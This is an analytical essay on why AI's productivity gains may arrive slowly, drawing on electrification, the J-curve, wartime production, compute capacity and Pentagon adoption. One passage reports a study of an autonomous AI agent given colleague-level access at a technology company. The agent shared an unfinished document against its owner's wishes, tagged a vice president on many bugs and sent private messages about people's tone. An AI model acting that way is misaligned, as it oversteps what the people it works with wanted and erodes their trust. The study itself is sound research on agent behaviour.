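Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

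Factory owners at first used motors much as they had used steam engines. They put one large motor in the engine's place and kept the shafts and belts, or divided the shafts into shorter ones, each with its own motor. That saved energy, as Baily, Byrne and colleagues point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). The much larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor, which let owners lay out the building to suit the work. Few made this change before the 1920s.

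Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to small electric motors. Their old buildings and steam engines still worked, and a better layout would not have earned back the cost of scrapping them. Electricity was expensive until large utilities took over from small local plants. Few architects and engineers knew how to design a factory around small motors, and they could learn only by building some. Fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, changed first because they were putting up new buildings anyway. Manufacturing productivity growth jumped in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

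By this analogy, a company that gives everyone a chatbot but changes nothing else about its work is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles the electric dynamo because people use it widely, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. They also expect it to speed up research, as the microscope did, but warn that economies have always taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

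The history explains why the gains from AI could come late, but it is a much weaker guide to how late. Much of the forty-year delay came from waiting for factory buildings to wear out and for electricity to get cheap. AI runs on computers that offices already own, and a firm can rewrite its procedures without replacing its building. But a firm that reorganizes around this year's AI models may have to do it again next year. Factory owners did not have this reason to delay, because a motor bought in 1900 still suited the same factory in 1910.

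### The productivity J-curve

An owner who buys a machine records an investment, but one who pays two workers to plan a new layout and train the others records only their wages. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this difference affects productivity figures.

Suppose the fan workshop's ten workers make 200 fans a week in 400 hours. The owner then takes two of them off the line for a year to design the new arrangement. The other eight make 160 fans a week that year, and the year after that all ten make 300 a week.

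| | Fans a week | Fans per hour, as measured | Fans per hour, counting the redesign as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| During the redesign | 160 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Afterward | 300 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Measured productivity first drops by 20 percent because nobody counts the layout the two workers produced, which was worth about 40 fans a week. It then rises by 88 percent, although the true gain over the original layout is 50 percent. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software would put American TFP 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

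If firms are now reorganizing around AI, their productivity figures could look disappointing for the same reason. But this argument could explain almost any disappointing figure. Firms wasting money on AI and firms building something valuable with it both show higher costs and no more output, and it may take years to tell them apart. The dip can also be large for a whole economy only if many firms are reorganizing at once.

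### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to reject the idea of AI as a new species or a superintelligence, and do not mean that its effects will be small.

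They divide progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the least predictable because it often needs many parties to agree. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

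In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that they would expect slow effects even if models kept improving fast, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They also disputed the claim that AI is spreading at record speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million, and two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work. "Deployment is not diffusion," they wrote, where deployment means releasing a product and diffusion means what people go on to do with it. As evidence, they noted that almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

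That last figure also supports the other side. Use of reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason. So the obstacle had been a menu, which one product update removed, rather than people's slowness to adapt.

### The replies, and a change of position

Scott Alexander, a blogger and a co-writer of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses humans, answered the essay in 2025. He thinks the main question is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such a loop would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI, such as waiting for regulators, lie mostly outside the technology. They admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if the loop was achieved.

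The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do. If it will, companies can pay people to record whatever work is left and train the next model on the recordings. That would settle what happens to jobs in the long run, but not how quickly firms would make the change, which is most of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about.

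A more direct reply is that advanced AI could do the adapting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that future systems might learn on the job and fit themselves into a company much as a new employee does. In that case, AI could remove many of the obstacles outside the technology. A system that can rewrite a bank's old software, for example, removes one of the bank's reasons for delay. But it could not change a licensing law or settle a quarrel between departments. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, compliance and political opposition among the steps that competitive pressure does not simply remove.

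Narayanan's latest version of the thesis is weaker than the one in the guide. In July 2026, in a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had said it would hold even for AI that improved itself. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His new position is more cautious and easier to defend, but it no longer offers much reassurance about the case that worries the thesis's critics most.

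### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent of paid projects

Some of the gap may never have been unused ability, because tests can make AI look better at work than it is. A test score is usually an average over many tasks, while a business needs to know that a system will get the same task right every time. In a paper summarized by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors found that the reliability of AI agents had lagged behind their accuracy, and proposed measuring the two separately.

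The clearest evidence that tests overstate AI's abilities came in October 2025 from *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, together with the brief and files for each. The 240 projects covered 23 fields, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken over 100 hours.

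AI agents got the same brief and files as the freelancers. Three evaluators compared each result with the freelancer's original and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Those were mostly small jobs, worth 1.2 percent of the total price of all the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' results, missing pieces in 36 percent and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent. For example, one video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. At about the same time, OpenAI's test of specialized office tasks found that the best models came close to human experts.

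Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The other models in its results table scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent.

People who believe in a large reserve of unused ability can point to how little time anyone has had to react. In October 2025 the agents could do almost none of this work, so firms had little to leave unused. One of them can now do two projects in five, but it came out only a few weeks ago, and hardly any clients can have changed how they hire since then. Failures also do the client fairly little harm, because problems such as a video being too short are easy to see. Suppose a client with ten jobs at $200 each tries the AI first on all of them, as any client could do today. If it succeeds on four, the client pays freelancers $1,200 instead of $2,000, saving $800 minus the price of the AI and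 the time spent looking at ten results.

The skeptics can reply that the agent still fails on three projects in five, and that the index leaves out much of what makes ordinary work hard. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking with the client or working in a team, and every brief was complete enough for a professional to finish the job from it. Evaluators needed only about 11 minutes for each judgment because they could compare the agent's work with the freelancer's version, which a real client would not have.

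Both readings are partly right, but the rise mainly weakens the skeptical argument that AI cannot do whole projects, which was true in 2025 and is becoming less true every few months. The argument that organizations are slow gets stronger as the models improve, because lack of ability then explains less of whatever gap remains.

### Use and effects in late 2026

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share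 as before.

This is still fast by the standards of earlier technologies. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that the share of American employees using AI at work doubled from 20 to 40 percent in two years, and that the internet took around five years to spread as far. But in November 2026 Vinsel, a historian of technology, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable." Gallup's survey gives some support to both views, because a majority of employees use AI but most of those users don't use it daily.

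Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. There has been no economy-wide surge so far, but the people who use AI most could still be making useful gains. If the 16 percent of workers who use it daily each saved two hours in a 40-hour week, total hours would fall by 0.8 percent for the same output. Output per hour would then see a one-time gain of about 0.8 percent, which would be easy to miss because productivity growth varies by that much for other reasons.

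The uneven results between firms are better evidence for the organizational view than the national average is. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) attributes them to absorptive capacity, management researchers' term for a company's ability to recognize and apply outside knowledge. That is one possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's leading and typical corporate customers, who can all use the same models.

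### Small teams in large companies

Speeding up one step of a process has a limited effect if the other steps stay slow. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) gives the example of an economy that makes only essays and buildings. Suppose people want equal amounts of both, and each takes an hour of work. AI then makes writing a hundred times faster. An essay and a building now take 1.01 hours together instead of 2, so the economy can produce almost twice as much. Even instant writing would only double output, because each building would still take an hour. Economists trace the idea to William Baumol's work in the 1960s. The article's doubts about whether AI could keep improving have aged badly, but this argument does not depend on them.

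AI can also create work for other people. The essay quotes a lawyer who says that in the 1970s the parties to a multimillion-dollar deal could make do with 15 pages, because retyping was a nuisance. With AI, they could draft clauses for the thousand most likely problems and argue about them for weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar arms races in law and scientific research, where much of the extra output would cancel out.

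Something like this may be happening inside companies. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing the same story from executives at a Midwestern manufacturer, a Californian software firm, a European consultancy and an East Coast bank. In almost every company, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year ago. They finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months, and in doing so take over work that belongs to the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. As a result, the companies have seen infighting and confusion but no general boom.

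If a company of 10,000 people had five such teams of three, and each member did the work of ten people, the teams would add the equivalent of 135 workers, or 1.4 percent of the staff. If each member did the work of a hundred, they would add 1,485, or nearly 15 percent. The company would notice the larger gain in its accounts. Either the higher multiples are exaggerated, which is likely when executives describe their best teams, or most of the extra work is held up before it reaches a customer. Mollick offers no measurements that would show which explanation is right.

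Mollick blames the design of the products as well as the companies. He calls today's AI "single-player" because each system works with one person, or lets one person direct many agents. If a company gives each of its 10,000 employees an AI system, it has 10,000 private accounts, and what one person learns doesn't automatically reach the others. He suggests several changes, such as AI that joins a team as a member, shared libraries of instructions, and processes that run with few or no people. Each would require decisions that most companies have not made, including whose orders the AI should follow. On his own team, Anthropic's Claude Tag took instructions from everyone in the chat and produced a lot of material, with confusing results.

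### An AI teammate at Google

Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied this problem in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026). Google researchers and developers gave more than 20 teams at a large technology company an AI agent with its own account, much the same access as a colleague, and permission to act without being asked. Over five months it sent more than 11,000 responses. Researchers who had not helped design the agent then interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

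The agent was often useful. It filed bugs, summarized long discussions and found problems that people had missed. One engineer's design document had been lost in a chat for a month when a manager asked the agent for good documents. The agent found it, and the manager approved it. Some people called the agent a lifesaver, and others learned to ignore it.

Most of the trouble came from unwritten rules. The agent treated every file as current, so it commented repeatedly on contradictions between old drafts and new ones, and developers lost a morning reading the comments. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When a colleague asked how a poster was going, it posted a link to an unfinished version that the owner had not wanted anyone to see. It interrupted friendly arguments to suggest meetings, which somebody had to decline.

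The agent also changed how people treated each other. One engineer noticed that when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and stayed silent. Several people felt watched, particularly after it sent private messages about their tone. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, into chats the agent could not read, which hid context it needed to behave better.

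These findings support the organizational view only in part. Knowing which draft is current or when someone is joking is an ability, and future models may be better at it. The Remote Labor Index would not detect this weakness because it excludes teamwork. But new employees also arrive without this knowledge and pick it up from colleagues over several months, while those colleagues gradually trust them with more. Participants wanted the same arrangement for the agent. One team gave it low-risk tasks inside its own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct. On another team, one person learned early not to trust the agent and began to ignore it. People who felt they had no say in how it was used were less tolerant of its mistakes.

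The study did not measure whether the teams got more done, and eight of the 17 people had used the agent for a month or less. The developers had also set it to act on its own as much as possible, partly to see what would happen. A more cautious agent would probably have annoyed fewer people, but some of its best work, including finding bugs that nobody had asked it to look for, came from that freedom.

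## Where the comparison with war production holds and where it fails

American mobilization was fast because the country had spare workers, a government that would buy almost any quantity of arms, the legal power to stop civilian production, and firms whose skills carried over at least partly to weapons. AI also has spare resources of a kind, and skills in using it transfer fairly well. But no buyer wants almost unlimited amounts of AI's work, and nobody can order firms to give up their old methods.

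### The wartime conditions and their counterparts

The main spare resource in 1940 was people, but for AI it is computing power, because existing models need chips to run. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison, and that between 12 and 16 million of those were running. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of them. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media. Because these chips were already in use for less urgent work, they were more like the car plants of 1941 than like the unemployed.

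Computing power is much easier to convert than a car plant because no production line has to be torn out. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Tennessee, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data center. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though higher prices explain part of the increase.

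AI has no close equivalent of the wartime government as a buyer. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of American GDP. That money buys the capacity to do AI work, but suppliers still have to find customers for the work one firm at a time. *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom* (Singhal, Kortis and Mischke, 2026) points out that the boom has yet to reshape investment across the wider industrial economy. The wartime government paid to convert its suppliers' factories, whereas an insurer that reorganizes around AI has to pay for the change itself and gains only if its costs fall or its customers buy more.

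AI companies are the closest equivalent to wartime buyers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. These researchers have urgent work, they can test much of the output by running it, and their employer supplies the chips. Few other workers have all three advantages.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A few executives could therefore redirect most of it without a new law, though Google and Meta would lose advertising income if they took too much computing power from the systems that choose what users see.

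But nobody controls the firms that might use AI the way the government controlled carmakers during the war. The ban on making civilian cars freed plants, managers and workers at the same time, and carmakers could not carry on as before. A bank adopting AI has to keep its old process running while it builds a new one, and both jobs need the same experienced people.

Skills may transfer more easily than they did in 1942. Ford had to adapt its car methods to bombers, while the same AI model can draft a contract and write a program. People who learn to use it for one task have learned part of what they need for the next. Methods for checking the results are harder to transfer, so AI should spread fastest into work that resembles programming. Similarly, firms began war production sooner when their new product was close to their old one.

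### How much extra use the chips could serve

Even after engineers knew how to build a B-24, each plane took thousands of hours of work and tons of metal. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) points out that once an AI system is trained, millions of copies can run in parallel. An improvement can also reach every user at once, whereas each aircraft plant had to become efficient through its own experience.

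Each copy of an AI model still needs chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's main Nvidia Blackwell chips, 3.4 million in total, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. These chips made up about 40 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The answer depends heavily on how much the model reads before it writes, because a long input slows both steps. Reading mostly requires calculation, while writing mostly requires moving data in and out of memory.

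| Tokens read for each 1,000 written | Kind of use | Tokens written per second, all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Typical request from a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent session | 500 million |

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. At the rate for a typical coding request, the chips could write about 520 trillion tokens a day, enough for 520 million people using AI as much as Meta's employees did.

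Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If everyone used that many each day, the same chips could serve only about 21 million people, fewer than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

Both figures are generous, because they assume that the chips do nothing else and that demand is even around the clock. If everyone worked the same eight hours, the chips could serve about 170 million light users or 7 million heavy ones. The best models of late 2026 may also be larger than Kimi K2.6, which would lower the numbers further. But the estimate treats each request as new, and the numbers could be higher if systems saved work by storing text they had already processed.

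The world could probably give a great many office workers modest help from AI at short notice, but it could not give each of them a team of agents running all day, which is how people at the AI companies increasingly work. If office workers suddenly rushed to work that way, prices would rise and the chips would go to whoever could pay most.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year while use was growing about tenfold, and warned that a shortage was close. Chip rents had risen about 30 percent that year, and Anthropic was cutting customers' allowances at busy hours. Supply has since grown somewhat faster than Epoch AI estimated. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on communication between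 chips, both of which have improved quickly.

By late November there were signs of slack. According to *SpaceX reportedly cuts Blackwell chip rents by up to about 35%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had cut the rent on small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in recent weeks. The publication then reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

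The surplus looks small so far. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 50,000 of them equal less than half a percent of the chips that were running at the end of 2025. SpaceX's lower rents only bring small customers close to what large ones already paid. And Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November, still said demand exceeded supply. If the surplus grew, a chip shortage could not explain slow deployment, and the cause would have to be the models or the firms using them.

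Companies can add chips faster than the wartime government could add plants. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months. During 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut the time it took to install new ones from about three months to a few weeks. But growth beyond the chips already made depends on factories and power supplies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The chips sold by early 2026 could already draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

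Redirecting chips from other uses can postpone that limit only once. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if they start with 20 percent and expand a third faster than the world as a whole, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power every year, the industry would have to more than double its annual investment, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion.

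### A reserve that refills

Hiring the unemployed in 1941 left employers with fewer people to hire in 1942, but AI's unused capacity can grow even while firms use it, because the models keep improving. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months, so a sudden push to hand freelance projects to AI would release far more capacity today than in October 2025.

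The size of any release therefore depends on when it happens, and any measurement of the gap soon goes out of date. The 1930s are a better precedent than the war in this respect, since Field argues that useful methods accumulated for a decade before the largest orders arrived. AI models have improved far faster than railroads or power stations did, so a year's delay changes the size of the release much more.

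Constant improvement in AI models can also disrupt the firms that adopt them early, as design changes disrupted Willow Run, though replacing a model is usually much cheaper than replacing a steel die. But it lets the same supply of chips do more work. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly, which would leave the largest models for work such as coding, where the extra ability justifies the price.

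Another difference is that firms mostly use AI to make things they were already making. The aircraft plants lost their main product in 1945, but a company that uses AI to answer customers or write software will still need to do that work next year. This is the best reason to expect the gains from AI to last longer than those of the war plants.

Not all of the use will last, however. Remote work and telehealth both settled well below their peaks, and a firm that adopted AI in a hurry may drop the parts that never worked. The equipment also ages, and some of today's chips may lose their value quickly even during a boom. Anthropic, for example, is giving up its H200s while its total spending on computing climbs. Many war plants also lost their value quickly, but after the boom had ended.

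### Robots and other physical work

Physical work is closer to the wartime case because somebody has to build each machine. Epoch AI's robot study starts from a hypothetical leap in ability that would let robots do most manual jobs and make demand for them almost unlimited. Most of today's humanoid robots can't do much useful work, and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. So the study is about how fast factories could respond to a new capability, not about releasing an existing one.

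Epoch AI applied its wartime growth multiples of 1.4 to 2.2 to the current trend for each type of robot.

| | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 | Doubling time after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 5–8 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 10–16 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 10–16 months |

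Output that doubles every ten months grows 2.3-fold in a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2-fold to about 5-fold, so output of four-legged robots would double about every five to seven months. The same arithmetic gives roughly 10 to 20 months for robotic arms, so Epoch AI's range looks a little optimistic for them.

No such growth could start until new factories opened. Epoch AI thinks a Chinese firm with unlimited money could build one in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, less than half the time Ford needed to finish its first bomber at Willow Run. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but refitting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

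The scarcest part is likely to be the reducer, a set of precise gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs one at each major joint. In Epoch AI's basic design, six of these reducers are planetary, and the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. That limits humanoids to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the 16,000 made in 2025, even if no other industry bought any. Hands as complex as those Tesla is developing could triple the number of reducers per robot. Makers could expand, since the work needs neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking. Until they do, a shortage of reducers could hold up robot production, as a shortage of machine tools in 1941 held up plants that had money and orders.

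These delays lower the forecast considerably. If the shock came at the end of 2027, the wartime growth multiples alone would put output at 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. When Epoch AI counted factories and reducers instead, it judged 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Epoch AI's lower estimates deserve more trust because much of the first year would go into construction, which a growth multiple leaves out. Reaching 10 million would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas.

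Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects an earlier gain from human workers. AI could watch manual workers through phone cameras, advise them as they worked, and plan production for the whole factory. Forethought roughly estimates that more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a total of about ten times. Forethought calls its note preliminary, and the total seems far too high for a forecast. The note assumes that advice could close most of the gap between average and excellent firms, although some of that gap comes from better machines or products.

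The general idea is more plausible than the number. Boeing's Seattle plant raised output per hour with many inexperienced workers, largely through better organization, and AI might help other plants do the same without waiting for robots. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. The latest doubling took six years.

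### The size of a one-off gain

An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate what the whole economy would gain if firms quickly released AI's unused ability. Suppose that today's AI could save 30 percent of the cost of tasks that make up 20 percent of the economy's output, after paying for chips and for people to check the results.

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

The economy could then produce the same goods and services for 6 percent less, or about 6 percent more for the same cost. If firms made all the changes within three years, growth would be about 2 percentage points higher in each of those years. If they took fifteen years, it would be 0.4 points higher each year. In either case, growth would then return to its earlier rate, though output would stay higher.

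The speed of the release affects how visible it would be in the figures. Bakker and colleagues estimate that TFP grew by 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, so a 6 percent gain released over three years would briefly match that pace. The same gain spread out at 0.4 points a year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. On these assumptions, existing AI is a useful reserve, but 6 percent is only about a quarter of the total rise in TFP over those twelve years.

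The reserve could also grow during the release. If better models doubled it to 12 percent while firms were still adjusting, a three-year release would add almost 4 points a year. But the gain would be smaller if firms used the saved hours to write longer contracts and hold more meetings, because saved hours raise output only if people use them to make something that others want.

### Objections to historical comparison

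In *Against historic normalization* (October 2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects to the habit of explaining the present through famous episodes of the past. He argues that people start out uncertain and settle on a story with a reassuring ending. Comparing AI with the nuclear arms race, for example, suggests that governments will manage the danger because they managed it last time. People mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima. Tooze thinks the greater loss is that they fail to notice what is new.

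His main example is financing. Nobody's savings depended on the atomic bomb, and he repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Private fortunes and borrowed money finance the AI boom, so stopping it could do severe economic damage. AI differs from war production in the same way. The US government could cancel bomber orders it no longer needed, but AI companies have to keep raising money from investors, who may lose patience before deployment is complete.

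The American war story is especially likely to reassure people because it ended with victory, jobs for nearly everyone and a long boom. A writer who compares AI with it may assume, without noticing, that AI will turn out as well. Germany's arms production also expanded rapidly, but it relied on forced labor, and Germany lost the war. But Tooze's objection is weaker against comparisons of narrow things, such as how long factories took to open. He also makes a comparison himself, identifying what is new about AI by contrasting its finances with those of the Manhattan Project.

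In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI, and the next year the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such language is steering policy off course, though she finds the nuclear comparison helpful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a released model does most of its harm later, through what other people do with it, whereas a nuclear weapon does its damage directly.

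That distinction also applies to productivity. The War Department decided both how many bombers to buy and how to use them. An AI company decides when to release a model, but its customers decide whether to rebuild their work around it.

### What a forecaster can still use

The growth multiples from the war do not apply to AI software. They measure factory output of finished goods, and even a very fast expansion raised that output to only four or five times its previous level in a year. The number of Codex users in corporate legal departments grew 108-fold, which is far outside that range, but this does not mean that legal work became 108 times more productive. The multiples are a reasonable starting point for forecasting robot production, as long as the forecast allows time to build factories.

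The delays in war production are a better guide to AI than the growth rates. Where a worker needs only permission or a feature that already exists, AI use could spread in weeks, as remote work did, and there are probably enough chips for light use on that scale. Where a firm has to redesign its work and check a new kind of output, the three years at Willow Run are a better comparison. An AI project may go faster because nobody has to make steel dies, but a forecast that a whole industry will make these changes in a few months would need strong evidence.

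Before any surge, a forecaster should also record which tasks AI already does reliably and at what cost, including the cost of checking. Historians still argue about 1941 because nobody kept such a record for American industry. Because AI models are improving so quickly, it would be even easier to mistakenly attribute a surge in 2028 to abilities they gained after 2026.

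## What could set off rapid AI deployment

AI could keep spreading at the pace of ordinary business decisions, or something could push many organizations to change within the same few years, as war orders did after Pearl Harbor. The push might come from the state, a recession, new competitors, a shortage of workers, a shock that rules out the old way of working, or a better product. Some of these would raise output a good deal, while others might only get more people to use chatbots.

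### Orders from the state

The American military is trying to spread AI by command. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a strategy to do this. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted staff to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he threatened the budgets of exercises that made no real use of AI. He also wrote that the department should redesign its procedures as if today's technology had existed from the start, rather than just add AI to them.

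The Pentagon's main AI tool for office work is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In August 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok and opened them to all 3 million of its people (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the administration took office, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper 2026). By September 2026, 1.7 million had used the portal, and about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI almost every day. Other counts are higher. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin 2026) gave 1.5 million daily users in June, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) gave a weekly figure that exceeds Harper's total for all users to date.

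Half a million is the most believable figure for regular use, because the larger ones probably include people who tried the portal once or twice. That is about 17 percent of the department, and Gallup found that 16 percent of all American employees use AI daily. So in less than two years, orders and easy access took a slow bureaucracy from almost nothing to roughly the national average. That is quick, but it doesn't suggest that orders can push use far beyond what people choose for themselves. User counts also don't measure what the department gains. Officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This saves hours but probably adds little to the country's defense.

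War drew AI further into military operations. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software, helped them do so (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, technical experts worked beside the staff and prototyped dozens of apps during the war (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

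The government's strongest tool for speeding up AI deployment outside its own offices is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the president can put government orders at the front of a company's queue, which officials do routinely. The president can also make companies accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities between military and civilian users. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but has barely used it since, and nobody knows how courts would apply it to AI. If the allocation power extends to computing, a president could ration chips much as the Controlled Materials Plan rationed steel.

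But these powers work on suppliers, so a president could make sure that the military gets a model first but could not easily use the act to make an insurer change how it handles claims. The act's loans and purchase commitments could pay for capacity, as the wartime government did. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for the act in its 2027 budget, including large sums for munitions, chemicals and minerals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). President Trump used the act in June to raise weapons output after the Iran war ran down American stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

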